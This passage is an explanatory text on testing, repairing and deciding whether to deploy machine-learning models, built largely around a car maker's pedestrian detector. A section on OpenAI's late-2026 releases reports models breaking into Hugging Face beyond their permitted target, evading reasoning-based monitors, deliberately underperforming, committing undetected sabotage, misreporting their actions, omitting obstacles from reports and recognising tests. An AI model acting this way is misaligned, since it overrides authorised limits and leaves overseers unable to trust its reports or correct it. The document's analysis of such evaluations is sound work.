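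An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much repairing one fault helps with others. They treat each cluster of similar mispredictions as a fault. They retrained a model on 85% of the inputs in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over three clusters for each dataset.

| Dataset | Targeted cluster | Other clusters |
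|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67 | 21 |
| Udacity (steering angles) | 87 | 19 |
| AndroZoo (Android apps) | 81 | 32 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 79 | 16 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. The gap between the columns supports this. But retraining on one MNIST cluster left about a third of that cluster's held-out images wrong and corrected about a fifth of the images in the other clusters. In the two-fault example, this would mean that repairing A removes only part of A and some of B. The clusters contain only inputs that the model had got wrong, so this experiment can't show regressions.

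If a model has few enough possible inputs, a team can check every one. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) did this in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, using small networks built so that their calculations can be read as program code. One network, which counts how often each value occurs in a list, scored 100% on its sampled tests. But given seven 4s, it counted seven and answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven. Another network of the same design was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all of which then answered every input correctly.

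Their attempt to repair a second kind of network went less well. This network had to list values from most to least frequent, so the right answer for 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 is 4, 3, 1. Before the change in training, it answered 4, 4, 1. Afterwards it answered 4, 1, 1, which was still wrong, but for a different reason.

### Finding more failures and repairing more of them

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the selection method that finds the most failures also supplies the best examples for retraining. For each of the same 15 methods as before, they retrained the model on the inputs that method had picked and measured its accuracy on the rest of the pool.

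In classification, the surprise method found the most mispredictions (105 on average), but retraining on the inputs it selected lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points. Selecting for *k*-multisection neuron coverage found only about 14 mispredictions but gave the largest average gain, 4.37 points. The surprise method did worst on Android apps from 2019. The model had misclassified almost every app the method picked, and accuracy fell by 27.9 points after retraining. Zhang and colleagues appear to have retrained that model on the selected apps alone, and so almost entirely on its own mistakes.

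The first MNIST setting is a less extreme case. DeepGini found about ten times as many mispredictions there as random choice, but retraining on its selection raised accuracy by 3.41 points, compared with 3.94 for random choice. Most of this difference comes from the scoring, because DeepGini had taken more of the difficult images out of the pool and left less to improve. With either selection, retraining removed about three quarters of the errors still in the pool, so finding more failures made little difference to the repair.

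Some models became worse with every method of choosing examples. One film-review classifier lost 1.0 to 3.2 points with each of the 15 methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model already well trained on a given kind of data gains little from a few more examples of it. The large gains came mainly from pools in which half the inputs were adversarial, and those gains raise the averages considerably. The ranking of methods also changed with the number of labelled inputs. One diversity method rose from last place to first as that number grew, so a team can't rely on a single ranking.

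The results also depend on which data is used for retraining. Guo and colleagues explain that some researchers update a model with the new inputs alone, while others add them to the original training data to limit "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, combining the new inputs with the original data was better for steering angles by about two points on average, while using the new inputs alone was better for Android apps by about one point.

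Vekariya and colleagues retrained the models on only the generated failures, then tested them on other generated failures and on the original test data. Before retraining, the models were right on only 2.8% of the generated images. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out generated images rose by about 87 percentage points, while accuracy on the original data fell by 2.0 points for traffic signs and rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs. The large gain shows that the models had learned to handle the kinds of alteration the fuzzer makes. It would be a poor guide to how much accuracy would change in use, where most images have no such alterations.

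### Testing the repaired model

The car maker should repair the model with one set of data and judge the result with another. You and colleagues report that some studies of repair methods used examples from the test set to fix the model, which can make a method look better than it is. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) avoids this problem by moving some test inputs into the training data and then measuring improvement on a held-out set.

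Once the failures in a test set have been used for retraining, the remaining examples can reveal regressions, but they can't show how often the repaired model fails in use. Suppose the maker labels 3,000 random images from customers' driving, finds 42 failures and retrains the detector on them. The old detector was right on all the other 2,958, so even an unchanged detector would get a perfect score on those.

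The maker needs two new sets of tests:

- **A fresh failure-seeking suite.** The maker runs the generator again on the repaired detector, starting from seeds that played no part in the repair. All variations on one photograph should stay on the same side of the split. Because the search now responds to the new detector, it can find weaknesses that the old failures don't reveal. If it still finds many failures in fog, the repair was incomplete.
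- **A fresh representative sample.** This measures the failure rate in use, including any new mistakes in clear weather. The maker must not use it to retrain the detector or to choose between versions.

If the maker only wants to know whether the new detector is better than the old one, it can skip most of the labelling. It runs both detectors on the same random images and labels only those on which they disagree, since the others don't affect the difference between their failure rates. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 images, and the old detector is right on 120 of these and the new one on 80. The new detector then fails on 40 more images, so its failure rate is 0.4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. This doesn't show how often either detector fails, because both may be wrong on images where they agree.

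Retraining can add failures, so a failure-rate limit from an earlier representative test also no longer applies. The 0.16% limit from one failure in 3,000 tests would still hold for the new version if the repair could only remove failures. Passing the same 3,000 tests after retraining does not lower the limit to 0.1%.

Repeated attempts need a further correction, even if each one uses a new sample. A detector with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a representative sample. If the maker produces ten such versions and tests each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance at 5% over ten attempts, each version would have to pass about 5,300 tests without a failure.

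## How should test results enter the decision to deploy?

The car maker now has two detectors, the original and the version retrained on foggy images, and it has results from generated tests and random images. It should set a limit on the failures it would accept before looking at those results, because a team that sets its limit afterwards can choose one that its model happens to meet. It should then sort the failures, estimate how often the plausible ones will occur, and check how those rates would change under likely shifts. After these checks, it should decide whether to deploy a detector, deploy it with restrictions, repair it or withhold it.

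### Setting the limits

The maker first states the use, for example "emergency braking on public roads, with a driver at the wheel". Without a driver, missing a pedestrian would be more dangerous, so the limits would need to be stricter. The maker then sets a tolerable failure rate for each level of severity. The last column of this invented example uses the 3/n rule to show how many random tests without a failure would support each limit with 95% confidence.

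| Failure | Highest tolerable rate | Clean random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a pedestrian in one image but not in the next | 3 in 100 images | 100 |
| Braking hard for nothing | 1 in 100,000 images | 300,000 |
| Missing a pedestrian until it is too late to brake | 1 in 10 million images | 30 million |

Random testing can easily check the first limit but probably not the third. For the most severe failures, the maker has to rely more on targeted searches and on safeguards such as a second sensor. OpenAI similarly considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks, and deployment simulation better for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

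The detector's failure rates of 40% in fog and 1% in clear weather are for misses in single images, so the 3% limit applies to them. But in fog the detector may miss the same person in image after image, which can amount to the most severe kind of failure. The maker therefore also has to count runs of misses.

### Sorting the failures

People check the failing tests and remove the invalid ones, such as images in which fog hides the pedestrian completely. They set aside failures that are valid but implausible in the stated use, such as a snowstorm in Singapore. The maker should keep a record of these, because a snowstorm would become plausible if the mak­er sold the product in Norway. The maker then needs to estimate the rates of the remaining, plausible failures.

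A team under pressure to release may be tempted to dismiss a failure as unrealistic. It can reduce this risk by writing the criteria for realism in advance and having the images judged by people who don't know which detector failed on them. Doubtful cases should count as plausible until someone has evidence that they are not.

Plausibility also depends on whether anyone would produce the input on purpose. Pixel noise that a working camera almost never produces is plausible if an attacker can add it. A person trying to get dangerous instructions from a language model will look for the rare wording that works. In such cases, the effort needed to find an input matters more than how often it occurs in ordinary use.

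### The 3% limit in fog

If fog makes up a share q of use, the original detector stays within the limit as long as

q × 0.40 + (1 − q) × 0.01 ≤ 0.03, so q ≤ 0.02 / 0.39 = 5.1%.

This assumes that the foggy test images are typical. If the fog after deployment is denser and the detector fails on 70% of foggy images, the threshold falls to 0.02 / 0.69, or 2.9%. The maker can use the lower threshold until it has a random sample of foggy images.

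The table gives the overall failure rate, in per cent, for different amounts of fog. The retrained detector fails on 10% of foggy images and 1.5% of clear ones.

| Share of fog | Original detector | Original, failing on 70% in fog | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| 3% | 2.17 | 3.07 | 1.76 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 4.45 | 1.93 |
| 10% | 4.90 | 7.90 | 2.35 |

The maker should run the same calculation for every other shift it can name. With the new camera, the original detector fails on 5% of clear images, so it would exceed the failure limit even without fog. A limit on fog can't solve that, so the maker would have to repair the detector or keep the old camera.

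The maker can deploy the detector without special limits if the estimated failure rates, including their margins of error, stay within the tolerable levels under every likely shift. If the excess failures occur in a condition that the car can recognise, and there is a safe fallback, the maker can deploy the detector within limits. Otherwise, the maker should repair the detector, or withhold it if no repair is available.

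### Comparing the two detectors

The original detector is better when fog makes up less than about 1.6% of use, and the retrained one is better above that. The fog suite can't show this threshold, because the retrained detector does better on it however rare fog is in use.

A suite built by attacking one model is also unfair to that model when it is compared with others. Suppose two detectors each fail on 2% of images in use, and half of each detector's failures are shared. If the generator collects typical failures of the first detector, the first fails on 100% of the suite and the second on 50%, although they are equally reliable. A suite built against the second would reverse the ranking. Running the generator on both detectors with the same seeds and budget removes this bias, but the generator may still find failures more easily in one than in the other. The maker should use a random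 sample to decide which detector fails less often.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in September 2026. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the company based a new test on that incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement on a known kind of failure, but even on that test, no failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

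Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the opposite order on a different test: GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Neither shows which model oversteps its limits more often in ordinary use.

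### One failure and a clean suite

A confirmed failure and a clean search are not equally informative. Suppose the maker thinks there is a 20% chance that the detector has a severe fault, and its search would find such a fault 70% of the time. After a clean search, the chance that the fault exists is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 7%.

The clean search is useful evidence, but the 70% is usually a guess. If the fault appears only in snow and the generator can't produce snow, the chance remains 20%. The maker could test its search by planting faults, as Rauba and colleagues did when they damaged a model's predictions for chosen groups. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

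A valid failure, by contrast, proves that the detector can fail in that way. The maker then needs to estimate how often it will happen, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the search shows that the detector does not detect a person pushing a bicycle out of deep shade until it is too late to brake. If such scenes make up 1 in 100,000 images and the detector fails on half of them, the failure rate is 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times the tolerable rate for the most severe failures. The maker should withhold the detector even if its estimate of how common these scenes are might be ten times too high, because the failure rate would still be five times the tolerable rate.

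Every model fails somewhere if the search goes on long enough, so the maker should judge each failure by its severity and frequency. If one failure could always block a release, nobody could release anything, and a careful team would be worse off than one that hardly searched. Suppose the bicycle scene occurred in only one image in a billion. The failure rate would then be 1 in 2 billion, or 1/200 of the limit, which would not by itself justify withholding the detector. But the maker also has to add up the rare failures, since 200 separate scenes like this would reach the limit.

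The team should also decide in advance how much to search, so that it can't avoid bad results by stopping early. It should consider what would happen without the new model, since keeping the previous detector on the road is not safer if that detector misses the same cyclist more often.

### Limits, monitors and fallbacks

A driver can't obey a rule that fog must stay below 5.1% of use. That figure is an average over all customers, and someone who lives in a valley where 12% of driving is in fog would have a failure rate of 5.7%. The maker has to turn the rule into a condition that the car can check while driving, such as visibility of at least 200 metres. When visibility drops below that, the car switches to a fallback, such as telling the driver that pedestrian detection is off and limiting its speed.

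The check will sometimes miss fog. Suppose fog makes up 10% of driving and a sensor recognises 80% of it without false alarms. The detector then stays on for 92% of all driving, made up of 90% in clear weather and 2% in fog. About 2.2% of its images are therefore foggy, and it fails on 1.8% of all its images. If the sensor missed half the fog, the failure rate would be just above 3%. The detector may also do especially badly in the fog that the sensor misses, particularly if both rely on the same camera. The maker has to test the fallback too, because a driver who relies on the detector may react slowly when it switches off.

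Outside machine learning, Jodat and colleagues show how failing tests can lead to such a limit, though in a study and not in an actual release. Their router program divides traffic into eight classes. They learned this rule from the failing tests:

IF class 5 + class 6 + class 7 > 0.75 × their combined maximum, THEN FAIL.

An expert confirmed that these failures came from overload, so they don't count against the program's design. But the rule also implies that operators should keep the combined traffic in those classes below 75% of the maximum. For the autopilot, a rule covers the first 300 seconds of a climb with the nose angle at −28 degrees or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or less. The researchers say developers could use this rule to build a safeguard against pilot error.

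A maker should check such rules before turning them into limits. On average, the models the rules came from identified 88% of failing tests, and 72% of the tests they predicted would fail actually did. Limits based directly on the rules would therefore allow some dangerous conditions and forbid some safe ones.

**Monitoring after release.** The car can report how much fog it encounters without anyone labelling images, and the maker can act when the share approaches 2.9%. This won't reveal problems such as a new camera, so the maker also needs to label a random sample of images regularly. Zheng and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the extra loss exceeds a tolerance set in advance, not whenever the data change. Applied to a failure rate p̂ measured on m images, with a limit τ, their kind of test raises an alarm when

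√m · (p̂ − τ) / σ̂ > 1.645,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the individual results. With 1,000 images and a limit of 3%, the alarm goes off at 41 failures. At 35 failures, the measured rate is already 3.5%, but the test stays silent because the excess could be due to chance.

For a safety limit, the maker may prefer to require evidence that the detector is still good enough. If the maker requires the 95% upper limit to stay below 3%, the detector can have at most 22 failures in 1,000 images. A result between 23 and 40 failures is inconclusive, and the maker should label more images or tighten the operating limits in the meantime.

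Zheng and colleagues measure the gap between the current decision and the best available alternative. At 4% fog, the original detector is within the limit with a failure rate of 2.6%, but the retrained one would fail on only 1.8%. A test of the gap can detect this difference, whereas an alarm set at 3% would not. But the gap could be zero while both detectors exceed the limit, so the maker needs both kinds of alarm.

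### Staged release

A limited release can provide the representative data that the maker lacked. Suppose the maker wants to sell cars in a foggier region where it has no customers. It first supplies a few hundred cars in which the detector runs but doesn't control the brakes, and labels one random image from each of 3,000 journeys. The detector fails on 36 of the 90 foggy images and 29 of the 2,910 clear ones.

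The overall failure rate is 65/3,000, or 2.2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.7%. The maker no longer has to guess the share of fog, which is about 3%, or worry that the detector fails on 70% of foggy images. It can let the detector control the brakes in some cars, then sell more of these cars if the results remain good.

A trial in July gives little evidence of how the model will perform in November fog, and the first buyers may drive differently from later ones. The maker should therefore decide beforehand how long each stage will last, which conditions it must include, and what result would stop the expansion. A few thousand journeys also can't show that the most severe failures are rare enough, so supervision and the fallback have to stay in place.

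OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice common problems but leave little time to measure rare ones.

### OpenAI's decisions in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Before release, OpenAI reran attacks that had bypassed earlier models' safeguards and ran new automated ones. It also began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools.

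OpenAI accepted one known weakness. Its monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which Astra was better at controlling than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that most of these findings came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. These points concern how often Astra misbehaves, but if a model can hide from its monitor, the monitor is a weaker reason to release it.

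On 28 September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain's explanation that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done.

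The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision. According to Rai's summary of its report, the model was due in October, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and misreported its actions in some tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that Jain told the newspaper the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a cancellation, with plans to use the same base model in later versions after an investigation into the cause.

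The decision fits the principle that serious failures can stop a release even when a model has improved in other ways. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. These accounts don't include the failure rates or the standard the model had to meet, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit fixed in advance or made a judgement after seeing the results.

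OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over concerns about honest reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the two new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released them with expanded monitoring and tighter limits on access to the less restricted versions. The problem may have been milder in the new models, or OpenAI may have relied more on its safeguards. Telling which would require failure rates that can be compared between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

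The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence for release, but its failures are still a reason for concern.

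## What part can generated tests play in showing that a system is trustworthy?

A maker that decides to release its detector may still have to convince a regulator, insurer or buyer that the decision was sound. In some industries, companies do this with a **safety case**, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. European engineers have used safety cases for decades, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

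### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Dong and colleagues build their safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that the maker wants others to accept, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Most arguments also need assumptions, which the researchers write down as "side-claims" that need their own support.

The car maker's top claim might be that automatic braking is acceptably safe on public roads in one region, with a driver at the wheel. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the maker replaces it with the claim that the car meets a list of safety requirements. This adds a side-claim that the list is complete and strict enough. The maker then supports separately the claim that the car meets each requirement.

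| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian in at most 3% of images | 65 failures in 3,000 random images from the trial, with an upper limit of 2.7% | Later driving will resemble the trial |
| The maker has searched for severe failures and dealt with those it found | Generated tests, with a record of what the maker did about each failure | The generator can produce the conditions that matter |
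| The car switches detection off when visibility falls below 200 metres | Tests of the visibility sensor and the fallback | Drivers notice the warning and take over |
| The maker will notice if the failure rate rises | A plan for labelling random images after release | The labels arrive soon enough to act on |

Generated tests directly support only the claim about severe failures, but they can provide evidence against any of the others. If a search shows that the detector starts to miss people when visibility falls to 250 metres, the 200-metre limit is too low, however well the sensor works. Supporting the 3% claim still requires the random images.

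The requirements themselves have to come from an analysis of the whole system. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. Engineers go through each flow of data and ask what would happen if a value were missing, late or wrong. For example, if the object detector gives a wrong label, the route planner could steer the robot too close to a pipeline. The engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how such errors combine into an accident, and use it to work out how reliable the detector has to be.

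That calculation starts from a tolerable accident rate, which someone has to choose. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while UK law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For the robot, Dong and colleagues favour comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but they found that hardly anyone had collected the data this requires.

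### A failure rate built from small cells

Generated tests could help to support the 3% claim if each counted in proportion to how often inputs like it occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed a model that does this, and Dong and colleagues extended it. The model divides all possible inputs into small regions called cells. If Qᵢ is the probability that the next input in use falls in cell i, and θᵢ is the model's failure rate within that cell, then

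θ = Σ Qᵢ · θᵢ, summed over all cells.

The detector's failure rate of 1.39% came from this calculation with only two cells, fog and clear weather. The researchers use far smaller cells to label generated tests automatically. They demonstrate the method on a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes, like red and green traffic lights.

1. **Divide the input space.** Each cell must be so small that every input in it has the same right answer. The researchers estimate a safe size from the closest points with different labels. In the Siemens example, they use cells 0.004 wide on a square of side 1, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
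2. **Estimate each cell's probability in use.** They place a small hump of probability on every recorded input and add up the humps, a method called kernel density estimation. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Qᵢ.
3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** They generate random inputs inside the cell, run the classifier on them and count the wrong answers. A labelled input in the cell supplies the right answer. If the cell has none, they treat the classifier's most common answer as right. If the cell contains conflicting labels, they set its failure rate to 100%.
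4. **Multiply and add.** This gives the estimate of θ.
5. **Attach confidence.** Each Qᵢ and θᵢ is itself an estimate with a variance V. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V(θ) = Σ [θᵢ² · V(Qᵢ) + Qᵢ² · V(θᵢ) + V(Qᵢ) · V(θᵢ)],

and the upper limit with 97.5% confidence is θ + 1.96 · √V(θ).

The rule for cells without labels can hide failures. Suppose a cell contains only pictures of a pedestrian in thick fog, and the detector answers "no pedestrian" for 90% of them. The vote treats "no pedestrian" as the right answer, so the method records a failure rate of 10% instead of 90%. Dong and colleagues recognise that this rule needs a strong assumption, that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They suggest paying people to label cells where this may not hold. When the data shift, many new inputs will fall in cells that had no labels before.

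### How the estimates turned out

The table compares the model's estimates with the ordinary error on held-out data, in per cent. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Data | Held-out error | Estimate, first version | Estimate, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
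| MNIST | 2.35 | 3.65 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 31.5 |

Both papers assume that the collected data represent the operating profile. If they do, the held-out error and the cell-based estimate are estimates of the same failure rate, but for the sparse points the held-out error is almost ten times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower cell-based estimates to the classifiers' robustness to small changes. The vote in unlabelled cells may be another reason, since the gap is much smaller for the dense points, where more cells contain a label.

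The upper limits also need checking. For the Siemens example, both papers list an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%. With that variance, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limit fits only if the researchers added 1.96 times the variance instead of its square root, or if the column really lists standard deviations. If a maker required an upper limit of at most 0.5%, the system would pass if the column lists standard deviations and fail if it lists variances.

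For images, the estimates depend heavily on how researchers apply the method. The two versions assessed MNIST networks with the same held-out error, but the extended version's estimate is about 77 times lower. The extended version used 70,000 seeds, the size of the whole MNIST collection, so most of them were probably images on which the network had trained. Neither paper checks its estimates against failures on fresh images from real use.

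### Why images are difficult

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Almost all of these cells would contain noise, and the recorded images would fall in a tiny share of the rest.

The researchers therefore use a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a list of 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the operating profile from these lists. The first version tests the most probable cells. The extended version picks k known images at random, generates small pixel changes around each and calculates a weighted average:

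θ = Σ wᵢ · θᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated probability of inputs like image i. The margin of error then reflects only the choice of the k images. It leaves out any error in the estimated profile, which may be the larger of the two.

Dong and colleagues applied this version to the underwater robot, whose detector recognises six objects in a simulated tank, and to a real wheeled robot that reads five traffic signs. They compared detectors with and without adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images. The training lowered the underwater robot's estimated failure rate, but it cut the wheeled robot's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

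They also assessed CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe covid-19 will be in patients with cancer. It takes only 11 inputs, so they could compare their estimate with one from 100,000 random samples. The two agreed. The agreement supports the calculation, but they don't report how often the tool was wrong about later patients, which would also have tested the assumptions.

For the car maker, the bigger limitation is that the generated tests in a cell are only tiny changes to familiar images, such as slight noise in the pixels. Fog or a new camera changes an image far more, so an estimate built around clear-weather photographs can't cover either.

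### Old data as a stand-in for use

Dong and colleagues admit that their assumption about the data often fails in practice. Developers tend to collect roughly equal numbers of examples of each class, however often each occurs in use, so that the model learns them all. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge, adding simulated inputs, and updating the profile after release. Collecting inputs for a profile takes fairly little effort because nobody has to label them.

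Test generators can also depend on the assumption that the data in use will resemble the training data. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool meant to avoid wasting effort on failures that would hardly ever occur. The tool uses the training data to estimate how common each kind of image is, multiplies this estimate by a score that indicates weakness in the model, and starts its search from the seed images with the highest product. This is a sensible way to find failures that matter if customers send the same mix of images. But if fog is rare in the training data and common on the road, the tool will give foggy seed images a low priority.

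*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) gives development tests a more modest role. Tests and checks during development provide some initial confidence, and experience in use then adds to it. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of that initial confidence and calculates the worst case consistent with it.

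Suppose development tests, generated ones included, make an assessor 80% confident that the car's visibility sensor fails at most once in 10,000 uses. The requirement is one failure in 1,000. In the worst case, the sensor either fails exactly once in 10,000 uses or just misses the requirement. After n uses without a failure, the assessor's confidence that it meets the requirement is then at least

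0.8 · (1 − 0.0001)^n / [0.8 · (1 − 0.0001)^n + 0.2 · (1 − 0.001)^n].

After 3,000 clean uses, this comes to about 98%. The result depends on the initial 80%, and no formula exists for turning a clean search into such a number. It also holds only if the operating profile stays the same. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the profile a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on experience in use. When there is little evidence, they accept that an operator may run the system under restrictions and relax them as confidence grows.

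### Starting from requirements

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues at Google (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that testing shouldn't centre on probability, because an average score treats all inputs and all mistakes as equally important. A model that is 99% accurate may have a dangerous weakness in the remaining 1%, and misclassifying a pedestrian is a much worse mistake for a self-driving car than misclassifying a can in the road. The researchers add that testing for distribution shift doesn't solve this problem if the result is still an average over a new distribution.

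Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to work more like software engineers, who write down what a program must do and design tests for each requirement, including tests of unusual situations. They also want developers to assign each test a severity and to publish the results with an explanation of how they chose the tests. They argue from examples and engineering practice and present no experiment. Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, makes the same argument.

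The pedestrian detector example supports their argument. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a person in a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of these people. This adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the detector stays well within its 3% limit. A separate requirement to detect wheelchair users would expose the problem.

But such a requirement still needs an acceptable failure rate, because no trained model is always right. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, also uses wheelchair users as an example. The paper explains that a single violation of a specification is a bug in ordinary software, but it treats a requirement for a learned model as a "soft" specification, which sets the highest acceptable failure rate for one kind of behaviour. Developers can then test that behaviour with selected real data, altered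 data, templates or newly collected examples.

If the maker sets the failure limit for wheelchair users at 3%, the system must handle about 100 typical images of them without a failure. A random sample would need about 100,000 images to include that many, so the maker should photograph wheelchair users specifically. Generated images can still reveal particular mistakes, such as confusing a wheelchair with a pram.

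A list of requirements can also be incomplete. It may not cover a person pushing a bicycle out of deep shade until a search finds that failure and the maker adds a requirement for it. Overall rates are still needed to compare two detectors or add up many rare risks. Requirements work best as extra limits alongside a limit on the overall rate, with the strictest limits for the most severe failures.

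### What the tests leave out

A detector can cause harm only once it is part of a car. Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide testing into three stages: the model alone, the complete system, and the system after release. They found plenty of research on the first stage but little on the other two. Dong and colleagues' safety case covers only whether the detector names an object correctly. It does not cover whether the detector finds the object's position, recognises it in time and keeps track of it, all of which are needed for braking.

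A system with a second sensor still has to be tested as a whole. Suppose the camera misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and a radar misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 4% of pedestrians. If the radar misses only pedestrians the camera also misses, both miss 10%. Zhao and colleagues point out that an input hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other, so the maker has to test both sensors on the same scenes.

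People also change how a system behaves. A driver may look away more often after months of reliable braking, which makes it more dangerous when the detector misses a pedestrian. Testing the detector on generated images can't show this. Rostamzadeh and colleagues similarly warn of delayed effects and feedback between a model and the society that uses it.

Other harms never appear as wrong answers. A detector that recognises every pedestrian may still send their pictures to the maker without permission, and comparing its answers with the correct labels would not reveal this. Even when an answer is wrong, the oracle may not measure how harmful the error is. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a vision system that labels a person as an animal. An accuracy test counts this as one error, the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, although it insults the person.

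### Who chooses the tests

Whoever sets up a test generator decides which failures it can find. For example, a system's maker can avoid finding failures in snow by leaving snow out of the tests, without falsifying any results. A safety case is therefore more convincing if someone without a stake in the release chooses at least some of the tests.

Yang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an outside evaluator has to assess a contractor's fraud detector without a specification. She starts with the requirements her team wrote for earlier fraud models, then adds new ones based on past mistakes and data from actual use. Her report lists the model's main weaknesses instead of giving a single accuracy figure.

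An outside evaluator who runs the maker's generator with the maker's settings provides a much weaker check. The evaluator needs the freedom to add conditions, access to the model and, for any claim about the failure rate in use, a random sample of real inputs. The sample is often the hardest of these to get, because the inputs may be private. The maker should also give the evaluator the record of every search it ran, including those it stopped early. Otherwise it could run ten searches and show only the one that found the fewest failures.

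### What the rules ask for

Dong and colleagues wrote that engineers could not apply existing safety standards to systems with learned components, and that revisions were still under way. Lawmakers and standards bodies have since set out more general duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a lender's model for judging people's creditworthiness normally counts as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems take effect, the provider must test the model before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The provider must also keep the model suitably accurate and robust, and collect data on its performance after release. Separate legislation covers cars, so these duties don't apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

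In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and to involve independent assessors or experts who did not build the system. In 2020, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on testing AI-based systems, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers the lack of reliable oracles and ways of testing neural networks from the inside.

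Neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework specifies how failures that a test generator finds should count. A lender that used generated tests as evidence would have to explain in its safety case how it chose and counted them, and an assessor would have to decide whether to accept the explanation.
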